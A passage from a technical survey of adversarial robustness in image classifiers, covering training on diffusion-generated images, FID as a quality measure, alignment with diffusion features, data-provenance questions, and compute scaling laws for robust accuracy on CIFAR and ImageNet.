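| Swin-L (1,000 test images) | ARES | 197M | — | 300 | 3 | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Wang, Li and colleagues | — | — | about 4,000, mostly on web images | 2 or 3 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

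Pairs of rows from the same paper are the easiest to interpret. Huang, Chen and Lin's DINOv3 rows for ViT-B differ only in their training images, so the gap between them measures the effect of the generated images under that recipe. In Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch rows, ConvNeXt-B scores 4.3 points higher than ViT-B at nearly the same size and with the same number of attack steps.

Rows from different papers usually differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of a gap in scores. XCiT-L12 is larger than Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B and trained for more than twice as many epochs, yet it scores 6.7 points lower. The architecture, starting weights, augmentation and second attack step could all have contributed. Mo and colleagues' low scores are probably due mainly to the 10-epoch schedule, because the same two networks do far better in longer runs.

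Among the networks of 87 to 89 million parameters, the four best scores lie between 55.8% and 56.4%. This suggests that quite different recipes reach about 56% at this size, but the gaps are too small to rank the recipes because repeated runs can vary by several tenths of a point. The higher scores belong to larger networks, but there is no result here for a smaller network tested on the same 1,000 images as Swin-L and otherwise identical in design. The ARES rows also do not list the pretraining data. If Swin-L started from weights trained on a larger dataset than Swin-B did, that may explain part of its lead.

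## Using generated images as training data

Three of the ImageNet scores in the table above come from networks trained partly on synthetic images, which a generative model produced. Researchers first used synthetic images on CIFAR-10, where the images raised robust accuracy more than most changes to the loss have. They help because adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training.

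### Why robust training needs more data

To see why, consider a toy problem in which each image has 3,072 values, as many as a CIFAR image, and belongs to one of two classes. Each value is 0.05 in the first class and −0.05 in the second, plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier can identify the class reliably from all the values together, but only slightly better than chance from a single value.

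A simple linear classifier learns one weight per value by averaging that value over $n$ training images, with the sign flipped for images of the second class. Each weight is then

$$w_j=0.05+\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}\,g_j$$

where $g_j$ is a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On an unmodified image, the errors raise the score in some places and lower it in others, so they largely cancel. Under attack they add up. The attacker can lower the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of $|w_j|$, and because that sum ignores signs, errors in both directions make it larger.

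On average, the correct class leads by 3,072 × 0.05², or about 7.7. At ε = 8/255, the results are:

| Training images | Lead lost to the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.8 | 95% | 13% |
| 100 | 5.6 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Training on ten images gives decent clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Beyond a hundred images, more data does not noticeably improve clean accuracy but can still raise robust accuracy by 13 points. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a similar two-class model, robust accuracy also requires more data than clean accuracy, and that this gap grows with the number of values in the image.

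In deep networks, the same shortage of training data appears as robust overfitting. When Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images, robust accuracy at the last epoch was nearly 60 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images.

### From unlabelled photographs to diffusion models

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues dealt with the shortage by using more photographs. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to predict labels (called pseudo-labels) for a large unlabelled collection, and then ran adversarial training on both sets. This works only with a large collection of suitable extra images, which is not available for many datasets.

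In 2021, Gowal et al. and Sehwag et al. trained classifiers on images generated by DDPM, an early diffusion model that turns noise into an image over many small steps. Gowal et al. could not control which class their version produced, so they used an ordinary classifier to assign pseudo-labels.

Sehwag and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with generated images for 200 epochs, and it reached 60.60% robust accuracy. The same architecture had reached 56.17% after the same number of epochs with adversarial weight perturbation and no generated images.

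Wang and colleagues then tested whether a better diffusion model would help further. They kept almost all of the training pipeline from an earlier DDPM study but switched to images from EDM, a 2022 model that needs only about 20 steps per image. With a million images, 800 epochs and the same batch size, a WideResNet-28-10 went from 60.73% to 63.96%. Most later work builds on their recipe, now known as DM-AT.

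### The DM-AT procedure

1. **Get a generator.** It should be class-conditional, which means that the user can ask for a particular class. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues downloaded a trained EDM. For CIFAR-100 they trained their own.
2. **Sample images.** They generated 5 million for their smallest CIFAR sets and up to 50 million for the largest.
3. **Label them.** The label is simply the class requested from the generator, so no pseudo-labelling is necessary.
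4. **Filter, if the set is small.** To get a million CIFAR images, they scored all 5 million with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and kept the top 20% in each class. They used the larger sets unfiltered.
5. **Mix real and generated images in every batch.** Real images make up 30% of the batch when there are a million generated ones and 20% when there are more. Papers call this an "original-to-generated ratio" of 0.3 or 0.2, although the number is the real images' share of the whole batch.
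6. **Run adversarial training for longer than usual.** Wang and colleagues use TRADES with ten attack steps and β = 5, average the weights, and smooth the labels slightly. Their runs last from 400 to 2,400 epochs.

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) also found 30% real images to be the best share in a preliminary CIFAR-10 experiment, although it trains networks with provable robustness instead of using PGD. It skips the filter in step 4 and uses a random million images, because the filtering classifier could bias the selection. Skipping the filter also makes it easier to measure the effect of quantity, because in Wang and colleagues' results, going from 1 million to 5 million images changes both the number of images and whether they were filtered.

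Because DM-AT keeps the epoch length fixed, a run with generated images takes the same training compute as a run without them, if both have the same batch size and number of epochs. Wang and colleagues used this to compare synthetic sets of different sizes. All the runs below trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, and the scores are AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255:

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
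|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 91 and then fell by 9 points. With 500,000 or more generated images, the drop disappeared and the best checkpoint came near the end of training. The fair comparison is between the best checkpoints, where a million generated images added 9.0 points. The difference between the last checkpoints was 18 points, but early stopping alone provides half of that gain.

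The table also shows little benefit from very large sets at this schedule. A 400-epoch run processes 20 million images, of which at most 16 million are generated, so it would never use most of a 50-million-image set. Wang and colleagues needed longer schedules and larger networks to benefit from sets of that size.

### Settings that change with synthetic data

Some settings that work well on real images alone stop helping once there are enough generated ones. Wang and colleagues tried five stronger kinds of augmentation with a million generated images, and none beat ordinary crops and flips. Robust accuracy ranged only from 62.81% to 63.35% across all six methods. One of the five, IDBH, was designed for adversarial training and had done best without extra data.

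Adding generated images also raises the best batch size. Earlier work found that 128 was best for the 50,000 real images. With 5 million generated images and the same initial learning rate throughout, robust accuracy rose steadily from 63.90% at a batch size of 128 to 65.50% at 2,048. Someone who adds generated images to an old training recipe without retuning it would underestimate how much they can improve robust accuracy.

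The TRADES parameter β matters less with generated images than with real ones. Between β = 3 and β = 8, robust accuracy stayed within 0.4 points, while clean accuracy fell from 91.83% to 90.25%. Raising β above 5 therefore lowers clean accuracy without meaningfully improving robust accuracy.

Debenedetti and colleagues saw a similar pattern across their 320 CIFAR-10 models. They fitted a regression model to predict AutoAttack accuracy from the training settings, and synthetic data was among the three most important inputs, along with the loss and the number of parameters. Without synthetic data, the choice between PGD training and TRADES made a large difference, as did averaging the weights. With a million generated images, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more. A new loss that helps on real CIFAR-10 images may therefore add little to DM-AT, so it should be tested in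 both settings.

### Image quality and FID

The usual measure of how closely generated images match real ones is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, a tester runs both sets of images through Inception, an ordinary image classifier, and records the features from one of its last layers. The tester then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

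$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term is large if the generated images differ from the real ones on average, and the second is large if they vary too much, too little or in the wrong ways. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

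Wang and colleagues compute FID by comparing 50,000 generated images with the original training images. A low FID doesn't guarantee useful training data, because a generator that copied the training set would get an FID of zero and add nothing new.

They varied the quality of a million CIFAR-10 images by changing the number of sampling steps, then trained a WideResNet-28-10 on each set:

| Generator | Steps | FID | Clean | Robust |
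|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| Class-conditional | 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Class-conditional | 40 | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% |
| Unconditional | 5 | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| Unconditional | 20 | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a lower FID leads to higher clean and robust accuracy. This clearly holds for large differences, since reducing the FID from 35.54 to 2.48 added 5 points of robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues also found lower losses with better images over the same range of FIDs, and they included this effect in their formula for how robustness grows with compute.

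The evidence is weaker at the low end, where going from 2.48 to 1.82 added only 0.5 points. Five repeats of the 63.35% run had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so this gain is probably real, but most of the differences between 15 and 40 steps are too small to interpret.

The unconditional generator at 20 steps also has a better FID than the class-conditional one at 10 steps, but training on its images gives lower clean and robust accuracy. This is probably because its images need pseudo-labels from a classifier, some of which are wrong, and FID doesn't take labels into account.

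Comparing datasets gives another reason for caution. The next table compares earlier DDPM results with Wang and colleagues' EDM results, all obtained with a million generated images and a WideResNet-28-10. SVHN is a dataset of house-number digits.

| Dataset | FID, DDPM | FID, EDM | Robust, DDPM | Robust, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 60.73% | 63.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.58 | 2.09 | 32.06% | 35.65% |
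| SVHN | 4.89 | 1.39 | 61.09% | 61.85% |

FID fell most on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, by about 3.5 on each. Robust accuracy rose by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.8 on SVHN, so similar improvements in FID can accompany very different gains in robustness. The EDM runs also used class-conditional generation, and on CIFAR-100 they ran for half as many epochs.

### Doubts about quality as the main cause

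Huang, Chen and Lin suggest that image quality may not be the main reason synthetic data helps. They cite an earlier finding that diffusion-generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and propose that training on generated images leads a network to use simpler features.

To test this, they took trained CIFAR-10 networks and kept only the $K$ directions in feature space along which the features vary most. They call a network's representation low-rank if the network needs few directions to classify well. Recovering 99% of the original accuracy took 14 directions after ordinary adversarial training and 11 after DM-AT. When training also included their additional loss, it took 42 and 15, respectively.

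The evidence is mixed, though. Recovering 95% of the accuracy took 10 directions with DM-AT and 9 without it. Even if the pattern held throughout, it would show only that synthetic data changes the features, and that change could be a side effect of having more images. Huang, Chen and Lin present the idea as a direction for further work.

Wang and colleagues' own results support the doubt more directly. Adding a million images with an FID of 35.54, which are visibly poor by current standards, raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 57.8%. Better images added another 5.6 points. Image quality therefore matters a good deal on CIFAR-10, but even poor images partly make up for the shortage of data.

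The variety of the generated images may also matter. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* that generators produce too many typical examples of each class and too few unusual ones. Filtering by a classifier's confidence can make this worse, since typical images tend to get the highest scores.

Their alternative filter rewards a generated image for resembling some real image of its class, and also for differing from the class's typical examples. They tested it on ImageNet by adding 3 million generated images to the real ones and training a ViT-B/16 without attacks:

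| Images added | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 64.22% |
| 3 million, random selection | 73.54% |
| 3 million, highest CLIP scores | 70.88% |
| 3 million, resemblance and variety | 74.02% |

Choosing the images that best matched their class name, as scored by the image-text model CLIP, did 2.7 points worse than choosing at random. Liu and colleagues also found that variety becomes more valuable as the generator improves and as the training set grows. With an older generator that produced poorer images, resemblance to real images still mattered more than variety.

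These are clean accuracies, so they don't show which filter would give the best robust accuracy. They do give some reason to try random selection before trying a confidence filter on ImageNet. The paper's own filter is also fast enough to test, since scoring a pool of 10 million images takes about an hour and a half.

### Results on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so extra data should be especially useful there. The table shows results for the largest network that Wang and colleagues used, WideResNet-70-16, at 8/255. The first row comes from earlier work.

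| Generated images | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| 1 million | 400 | 70.21% | 38.69% |
| 50 million | 2,000 | 75.22% | 42.67% |

Robust accuracy was 8.7 points higher with a million generated images, but the number of epochs also doubled. The longer schedule alone probably explains little of this gain, because on CIFAR-10, training without generated images for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. The further 4-point gain with 50 million images is harder to attribute to the images, because that run was five times as long.

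Clean accuracy rose by more than 14 points in total. Synthetic data therefore improves robustness without lowering clean accuracy, unlike a higher β or a larger training ε.

### Results on ImageNet

Huang, Chen and Lin provide the main test of DM-AT on ImageNet. They used LightningDiT, a class-conditional diffusion model, to generate the 4 million images for the DINOv3 runs in the previous section, at 256×256 pixels. The scores are for AutoAttack at 4/255:

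| Network | Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | real only | 71.9% | 49.40% |
| ConvNeXt-B | real and 4 million generated | 74.4% | 54.34% |
| ViT-B/16 | real only | 73.8% | 51.62% |
| ViT-B/16 | real and 4 million generated | 74.7% | 54.88% |

Robust accuracy rose by 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for ViT-B. Both gains are many times larger than the variation between repeated runs, and clean accuracy improved too. This is good evidence that generated images can help adversarial training on a dataset with a thousand classes.

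How much generated images help depends on whether the runs with and without them took the same number of training steps. Huang, Chen and Lin don't say whether they did for ImageNet, and they don't give the share of real images per batch.

The FLOP estimate in the section on training costs suggests that all the runs were equally long, but anyone repeating the experiment should check this against the released code. If each epoch instead covered every generated image, the runs with synthetic data took more than four times as many steps, and the extra training could explain much of the gain.

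The weak baseline is a more serious concern, since Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B reached the same 54.3% on real images alone. Nobody has yet added synthetic data to that stronger recipe. The generated images may be making up for something the weaker recipe lacks, such as heavy augmentation, in which case they would add less to the stronger one.

However, 4 million generated images is a small set for ImageNet. It is about 3 per real image, compared with 20 for a set of a million on CIFAR-10. The same ratio on CIFAR-10 would give about 160,000 generated images, and at that size robust accuracy was still rising quickly as images were added. More generated images might therefore add several points of robust accuracy on ImageNet, but neither ImageNet experiment above tests this.

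### Aligning features with the diffusion model

Huang, Chen and Lin's additional loss, diffusion representation alignment, uses the diffusion model in a second way, as a source of features for the classifier to imitate. For each training image $x$ and perturbation $\delta$, the full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{TRADES}}-\lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\ r(x_t)\big)$$

Here $h$ gives the classifier's features for the attacked image, and $r$ gives the diffusion model's features for the unmodified image with a little noise added. The two sets of features have different sizes, so a small three-layer network $g$ converts the classifier's features to the size of the diffusion model's. The cosine is 1 when the two then point in the same direction. The strength λ is 1.2. Training updates the classifier and $g$ but not the diffusion model.

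The classifier has to match the diffusion features of the unattacked image when given the attacked one, which discourages it from responding to the attack. Diffusion features are a suitable target because they change less under attack than an ordinary classifier's features, while still differing strongly between images. Adversarial training alone tends to make a classifier's features less varied.

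After training, the user discards $g$ and the diffusion model. The finished network is deterministic, unlike Yagoda and colleagues' noisy classifier, so AutoAttack works on it as usual.

On ImageNet, the features come from a middle layer of LightningDiT. Two of its channels had abnormally large values that made the features less useful as a target, so Huang, Chen and Lin set them to zero. The table shows what alignment added to networks that already trained on synthetic data:

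| Dataset | Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 68.3% | 69.9% | 35.72% | 36.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/2 | 68.5% | 70.0% | 36.52% | 37.43% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 74.4% | 76.3% | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 76.9% | 54.88% | 55.53% |

The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with a million generated images. Clean accuracy improved by 1.4 to 2.2 points in every case. Robust accuracy mostly improved less, and only ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet gained more than a point. ViT-B/16 gained 0.65 points in robust accuracy, which is not much more than repeated ImageNet runs can vary. An earlier version of the paper reported this gain as 0.52 points.

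Alignment helps more when training uses fewer generated images. On CIFAR-10, it added about 2 points to a WideResNet trained on real images alone, but only 0.5 points to one trained with 20 million generated images. The benefits of the two uses of the diffusion model therefore partly overlap.

A control experiment supports the claim that the diffusion features themselves improve robustness. Huang, Chen and Lin trained an ordinary classifier with the same architecture as the diffusion model's encoder, on the same noisy images, and used its features as the alignment target in place of the diffusion features. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.62% with the classifier's features, compared with 64.12% with the diffusion features and 63.35% for DM-AT without alignment.

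Alignment may also help against attacks in other norms. In CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a million generated images, alignment raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 66.70% to 69.19%, a much larger gain than under ℓ∞ attacks. Alignment is worth testing on ImageNet, where adding synthetic data lowered the ViT-B's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks.

### What counts as extra data

Whether generated images count as extra data depends on what the generator was trained on. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 generator was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so its output contains no information from other photographs. The generated images still help because they are new combinations of what the generator has learned, which the classifier can't memorise as easily as a small fixed set.

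Wang and colleagues' results on Tiny-ImageNet show that training the generator on more images changes the results of adversarial training. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, using a million images from one of two generators. The result without generated images comes from Gowal and colleagues. All three runs lasted 400 epochs.

| Source of generated images | Clean | Robust |
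|---|---|---|
| none | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| EDM trained on Tiny-ImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| EDM trained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The first generator added 1.8 points of robust accuracy and the second added 9.7. Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator was trained on more photographs of the same 200 classes, as well as 800 other classes. The share of real images per batch also differed (40% and 20%), but that is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 8 points. Most of the second generator's benefit came from data outside the benchmark's training set, which reached the classifier through the generated images.

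Outside data can also enter through a component of the generator. LightningDiT uses a separate encoder, VA-VAE, to compress each image into a smaller grid of numbers, and the diffusion model learns to generate these grids rather than pixels. VA-VAE is short for "vision foundation model aligned variational autoencoder", which suggests that the encoder was trained to match the features of a general-purpose vision model. Such models are usually trained on far more images than ImageNet-1k contains.

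Huang, Chen and Lin don't report what data the encoder or any such model was trained on. Without checking LightningDiT's documentation, it isn't safe to describe the 4 million images as derived from ImageNet-1k alone. The question makes little difference to their own comparison, because every classifier in it started from DINOv3 weights and so had benefited from a very large outside dataset. It would matter for a classifier trained from random weights on "ImageNet-1k only".

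Filters and alignment targets can also bring in outside data. CLIP was trained on images and captions from the web, so a set filtered with CLIP reflects that data. Huang, Chen and Lin also tried Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general text-to-image model, as the alignment target on CIFAR-10. It raised robust accuracy only from 63.35% to 63.60%, a smaller gain than with the generator trained on CIFAR-10 itself, and results that use it no longer depend on CIFAR-10 images alone.

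Leaderboards separate models by whether they use external datasets. Wang and colleagues report that RobustBench listed the top CIFAR models trained on DDPM images as using no external data, and they describe their own models the same way. This is accurate for CIFAR-10, but scores within the category vary widely. Among WideResNet-70-16 models without external data, one trained only on the real images scored 57.14%, and one that added 100 million generated images scored 66.11%. The best model with external photographs scored only slightly higher, at 66.58%.

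Two models can both be labeled "no external data" and still not be comparable, so a results table also needs to give the number of generated images and name every dataset used to train the generator, its encoder and any filter.

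## How robust accuracy grows with compute

The best CIFAR networks in the previous section were larger than the baselines they beat and were trained for longer on more generated images. To tell whether a new method is better than an old one that used less compute, a researcher needs to know how much the extra compute alone would have raised robust accuracy. This can be estimated with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts loss or accuracy from network size, the number of training images or total compute.

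Most scaling laws are power laws, in which every tenfold increase in compute multiplies some quantity by the same factor. Suppose the part of the loss that training can still remove is 0.20 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase. It is then 0.15 at 10²¹ FLOPs and about 0.11 at 10²², so the second increase removes less loss than the first but takes ten times as much compute.

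The law makes runs of different sizes comparable. If an old method scores 70% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and its scaling law predicts 73% at 10²¹, a new method that scores 73% at 10²¹ is no improvement.

### The runs behind the CIFAR-10 law

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on seven sets of synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The sets differed in FID, the measure of image quality from the previous section. Five sets came from the diffusion model EDM, which they ran for 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 sampling steps to get FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.82. The other two sets came from two newer generators and had FIDs of 1.76 and 1.65.

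For four of the sets, they generated 100 million images and trained on 5, 10, 30, 70 or 100 million of them. The other three sets had 30 million images each. Training on 5 million images is equivalent in length to 100 epochs of CIFAR-10, and training on 100 million is equivalent to 2,000. Each network was trained on almost every image only once, so the number of images in the law refers to distinct images.

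All the runs used ten-step TRADES with β = 5, which takes as much compute as 27 forward passes per image. The law predicts the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. This loss includes a term for clean images and depends on β, so it can't be compared with the loss of a network trained in another way.

### The loss formula

The formula adapts one from the 2022 Chinchilla study of language models by Hoffmann and colleagues:

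$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, which shrinks as $N$ grows. The second is the loss due to limited data, which shrinks as $D$ grows. $E'$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. The exponent β is unrelated to the β in TRADES.

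Image quality enters through $B'$ and $E'$. With the fitted constants, the formula becomes

$$A=6.69,\quad \alpha=0.24,\quad \beta=0.23,\quad B'=9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28},\quad E'=0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Worse images raise $E'$ and lower $B'$. More of the loss is then permanent, and less of it is left for extra images to remove:

| FID | B' | E' |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hypothetical) | 9.89 | 0.480 |
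| 1.65 | 7.53 | 0.561 |
| 2.48 | 6.98 | 0.586 |
| 6.79 | 5.57 | 0.667 |

Image quality matters more in larger sets. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert loss into accuracy under the PGD attack: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. By this fit, improving the FID from 6.79 to 1.65 raises accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points with 5 million images and 5.8 with 100 million.

They fitted the main constants to the runs with the best images, then fitted the two FID exponents to three other sets. The formula also predicted the losses on two sets they had left out of the fit, with FIDs of 14.26 and 1.76. The fit was poor when they included the worst set, with an FID of 35.54, so they tried a more complicated formula in which poor images limit the benefit of a larger dataset.

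The fit excludes runs in which a network with fewer than 100 million parameters was trained on more than 10 million images with an FID below 10, because the smallest networks did worse on large datasets than the formula predicted. This removes 12 of the 40 runs on the best images. Including them changed the constants only slightly.

### A smaller network for the same compute

Training compute depends on both $N$ and $D$. For these WideResNets and ten attack steps, the rule is

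$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 7822\,N D$$

The usual estimate of training compute for language models is 6ND. The constant is much larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image and the attack adds many passes. The error was at most 1% across all the runs.

For a fixed amount of compute, a larger network means fewer images. The compute-optimal choice is the one with the lowest predicted loss:

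$$N^*=G\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad D^*=\frac1G\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

At this point, adding 1% to the network's size lowers the loss as much as adding 1% to the number of images. Since α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half, and the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. With ten times the compute, the network and the dataset should each grow about threefold.

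The earlier CIFAR-10 record was far from this balance. Wang, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters, and training it on about 100 million images, counting repeats, took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A network with 79 million parameters could train on about 340 million images for the same compute. The predictions in the table below are arithmetic from the published constants at an FID of 1.65, and the last row gives the measured results:

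| | Earlier record | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 267 million | 79 million |
| Images seen | 100 million | 338 million |
| Loss from limited size | 0.064 | 0.085 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.109 | 0.082 |
| Permanent loss | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Predicted total loss | 0.733 | 0.728 |
| Predicted accuracy, PGD | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| Measured accuracy, AutoAttack | 70.69% | 71.59% |

The smaller network loses a little robust accuracy from its size but gains slightly more from the extra data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of this size, a WideResNet-82-8, with the same compute as the earlier record model. It beat that record by 0.9 points and needs less than a third as much compute to classify an image.

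The formula predicts a gain of only 0.4 points. Repeated images may explain part of the remaining gain, since the earlier run drew its images from a set of 50 million, while the formula treats all 100 million as new. The new run also used slightly better images. Both measured scores are higher than the formula suggests, because AutoAttack scores are usually about a point lower than scores on this PGD test. The formula seems better at choosing between two training plans than at predicting either score exactly.

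With the published constants, the optimal network size at this compute is about 93 million parameters rather than 79 million. The difference hardly matters, because the predicted losses at the two sizes differ by less than 0.001. If the fit includes the small networks that Bartoldson and colleagues dropped, the optimum moves to about 89 million. Training confirmed the prediction, which is reassuring because the 79-million-parameter run lies in the region they had excluded from the fit.

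Someone who will use a classifier heavily may prefer a network smaller than the compute-optimal size. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving that size while keeping the same predicted loss requires about 2.2 times as many images, but only about 10% more training compute.

### Returns on more compute

Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The images included repeats, because the three best generators had produced only 300 million between them. By the rule above, training took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about seven times the compute used for the earlier record, and robust accuracy was 3.0 points higher.

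The formula shows how quickly the returns shrink. Substituting $N^*$ and $D^*$ into the loss makes the removable part proportional to

$$\text{FLOPs}^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\approx\text{FLOPs}^{-0.117}$$

Ten times the compute therefore removes about 24% of the loss that training can still remove. The next table converts this into accuracy under 40-step PGD for compute-optimal runs. It is arithmetic from the published constants, and everything beyond about 10²¹ FLOPs is extrapolation:

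| Training compute (FLOPs) | FID 1.65 | FID 0 (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| 10²¹ | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| 10²² | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| 10²⁴ | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| 10³⁰ | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

At 10²⁰ FLOPs, perfect training images would raise robust accuracy slightly more than a tenfold increase in compute would. Improving image generators and training methods therefore looks more practical than scaling up training runs, and Bartoldson and colleagues recommend the same.

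### The predicted ceiling

The last row of the table shows the ceiling that the formula predicts. That ceiling is near 90% assuming an unlimited supply of perfect images, and about 84% with the best generator in the study.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 H100 or MI300 cards, and roughly five billion times the compute of the earlier record. The exponent is only a rough guide because the curve is almost flat there. With the rounded constants, the curve gives 88.7% at 10³⁰ FLOPs and never reaches the human estimate of 90.46% (see the section on checking scores).

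The ceiling depends on two long extrapolations. The formula gives a loss of about 0.73 for the largest and best-trained networks in the main fit, while the ceiling corresponds to a loss of 0.48. Both the formula and the linear relationship between loss and accuracy have to hold across that range. The linear relationship fits the observed runs very well (R² = 0.98), but nobody has observed a loss near 0.5.

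The choice of formula matters too. Bartoldson and colleagues derived the law in three ways, and these are the predictions for 10²⁵ FLOPs with an FID of 1.76:

| Approach | Predicted loss | Accuracy from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Power law through the lowest loss at each amount of compute | 0.50 | 88% |
| The formula above | 0.61 | 80% |
| The formula in which poor images limit the benefit of more data | 0.63 | 79% |

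The first approach has no permanent loss, so its predicted loss can fall towards zero. The third gives a permanent loss of 0.52 for perfect images, which lowers the accuracy ceiling from 90% to about 87%. All three approaches imply that the network behind the earlier record was too large for its compute. This finding concerns amounts of compute close to those in the experiments, so it is much more reliable than the forecasts for 10²⁵ or 10³⁰ FLOPs.

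### Weaker returns in a second study

Debenedetti and colleagues also looked for a law on CIFAR-10, using the 320 models mentioned earlier. They divided the range of training compute into 19 equal bins, took the model with the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a power law to those models:

$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

The constant 50.86 depends on the unit of compute, which has to be much larger than one FLOP for the formula to match the reported scores. The exponent is 0.01 whatever the unit, so ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, and a model at 60% would gain about 1.4 points. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

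Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that compute helps adversarial training much less than ordinary training. They didn't fit a comparable scaling law to ordinary training runs, so this comparison relies on growth rates from other studies.

The two studies differ in what they measured and in how they spent the extra compute:

| | Bartoldson and colleagues | Debenedetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
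| What the law predicts | TRADES loss under 40-step PGD | AutoAttack accuracy |
| Synthetic images | 5 to 100 million, nearly all new | none, or 1 million with repeats |
| Network size | 6 to 316 million parameters | 36 to 266 million parameters |
| Training method | the same settings, apart from batch size and learning rate | varying loss, attack steps, epochs, activation and weight averaging |
| Limit built into the formula | yes | no |
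| Gain from 10 times the compute, up to about 10²⁰ FLOPs | about 4 points | about 1.4 points |

The difference in synthetic data probably explains much of the gap in the last row. Longer runs in the second study mostly repeated the same images, which helps less than adding new ones. That study also used some of its compute for extra attack steps, and its scaling law covers models with and without synthetic data. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves found that models trained with synthetic data gained clearly more from compute.

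Their training code may also have lowered the scores. Their best model reached 60.14%. When they copied a published recipe with a reported score of 63.58%, they got 59.92% and couldn't find the cause despite careful checks. That 3.7-point shortfall is larger than the gain their law predicts from 100 times as much compute.

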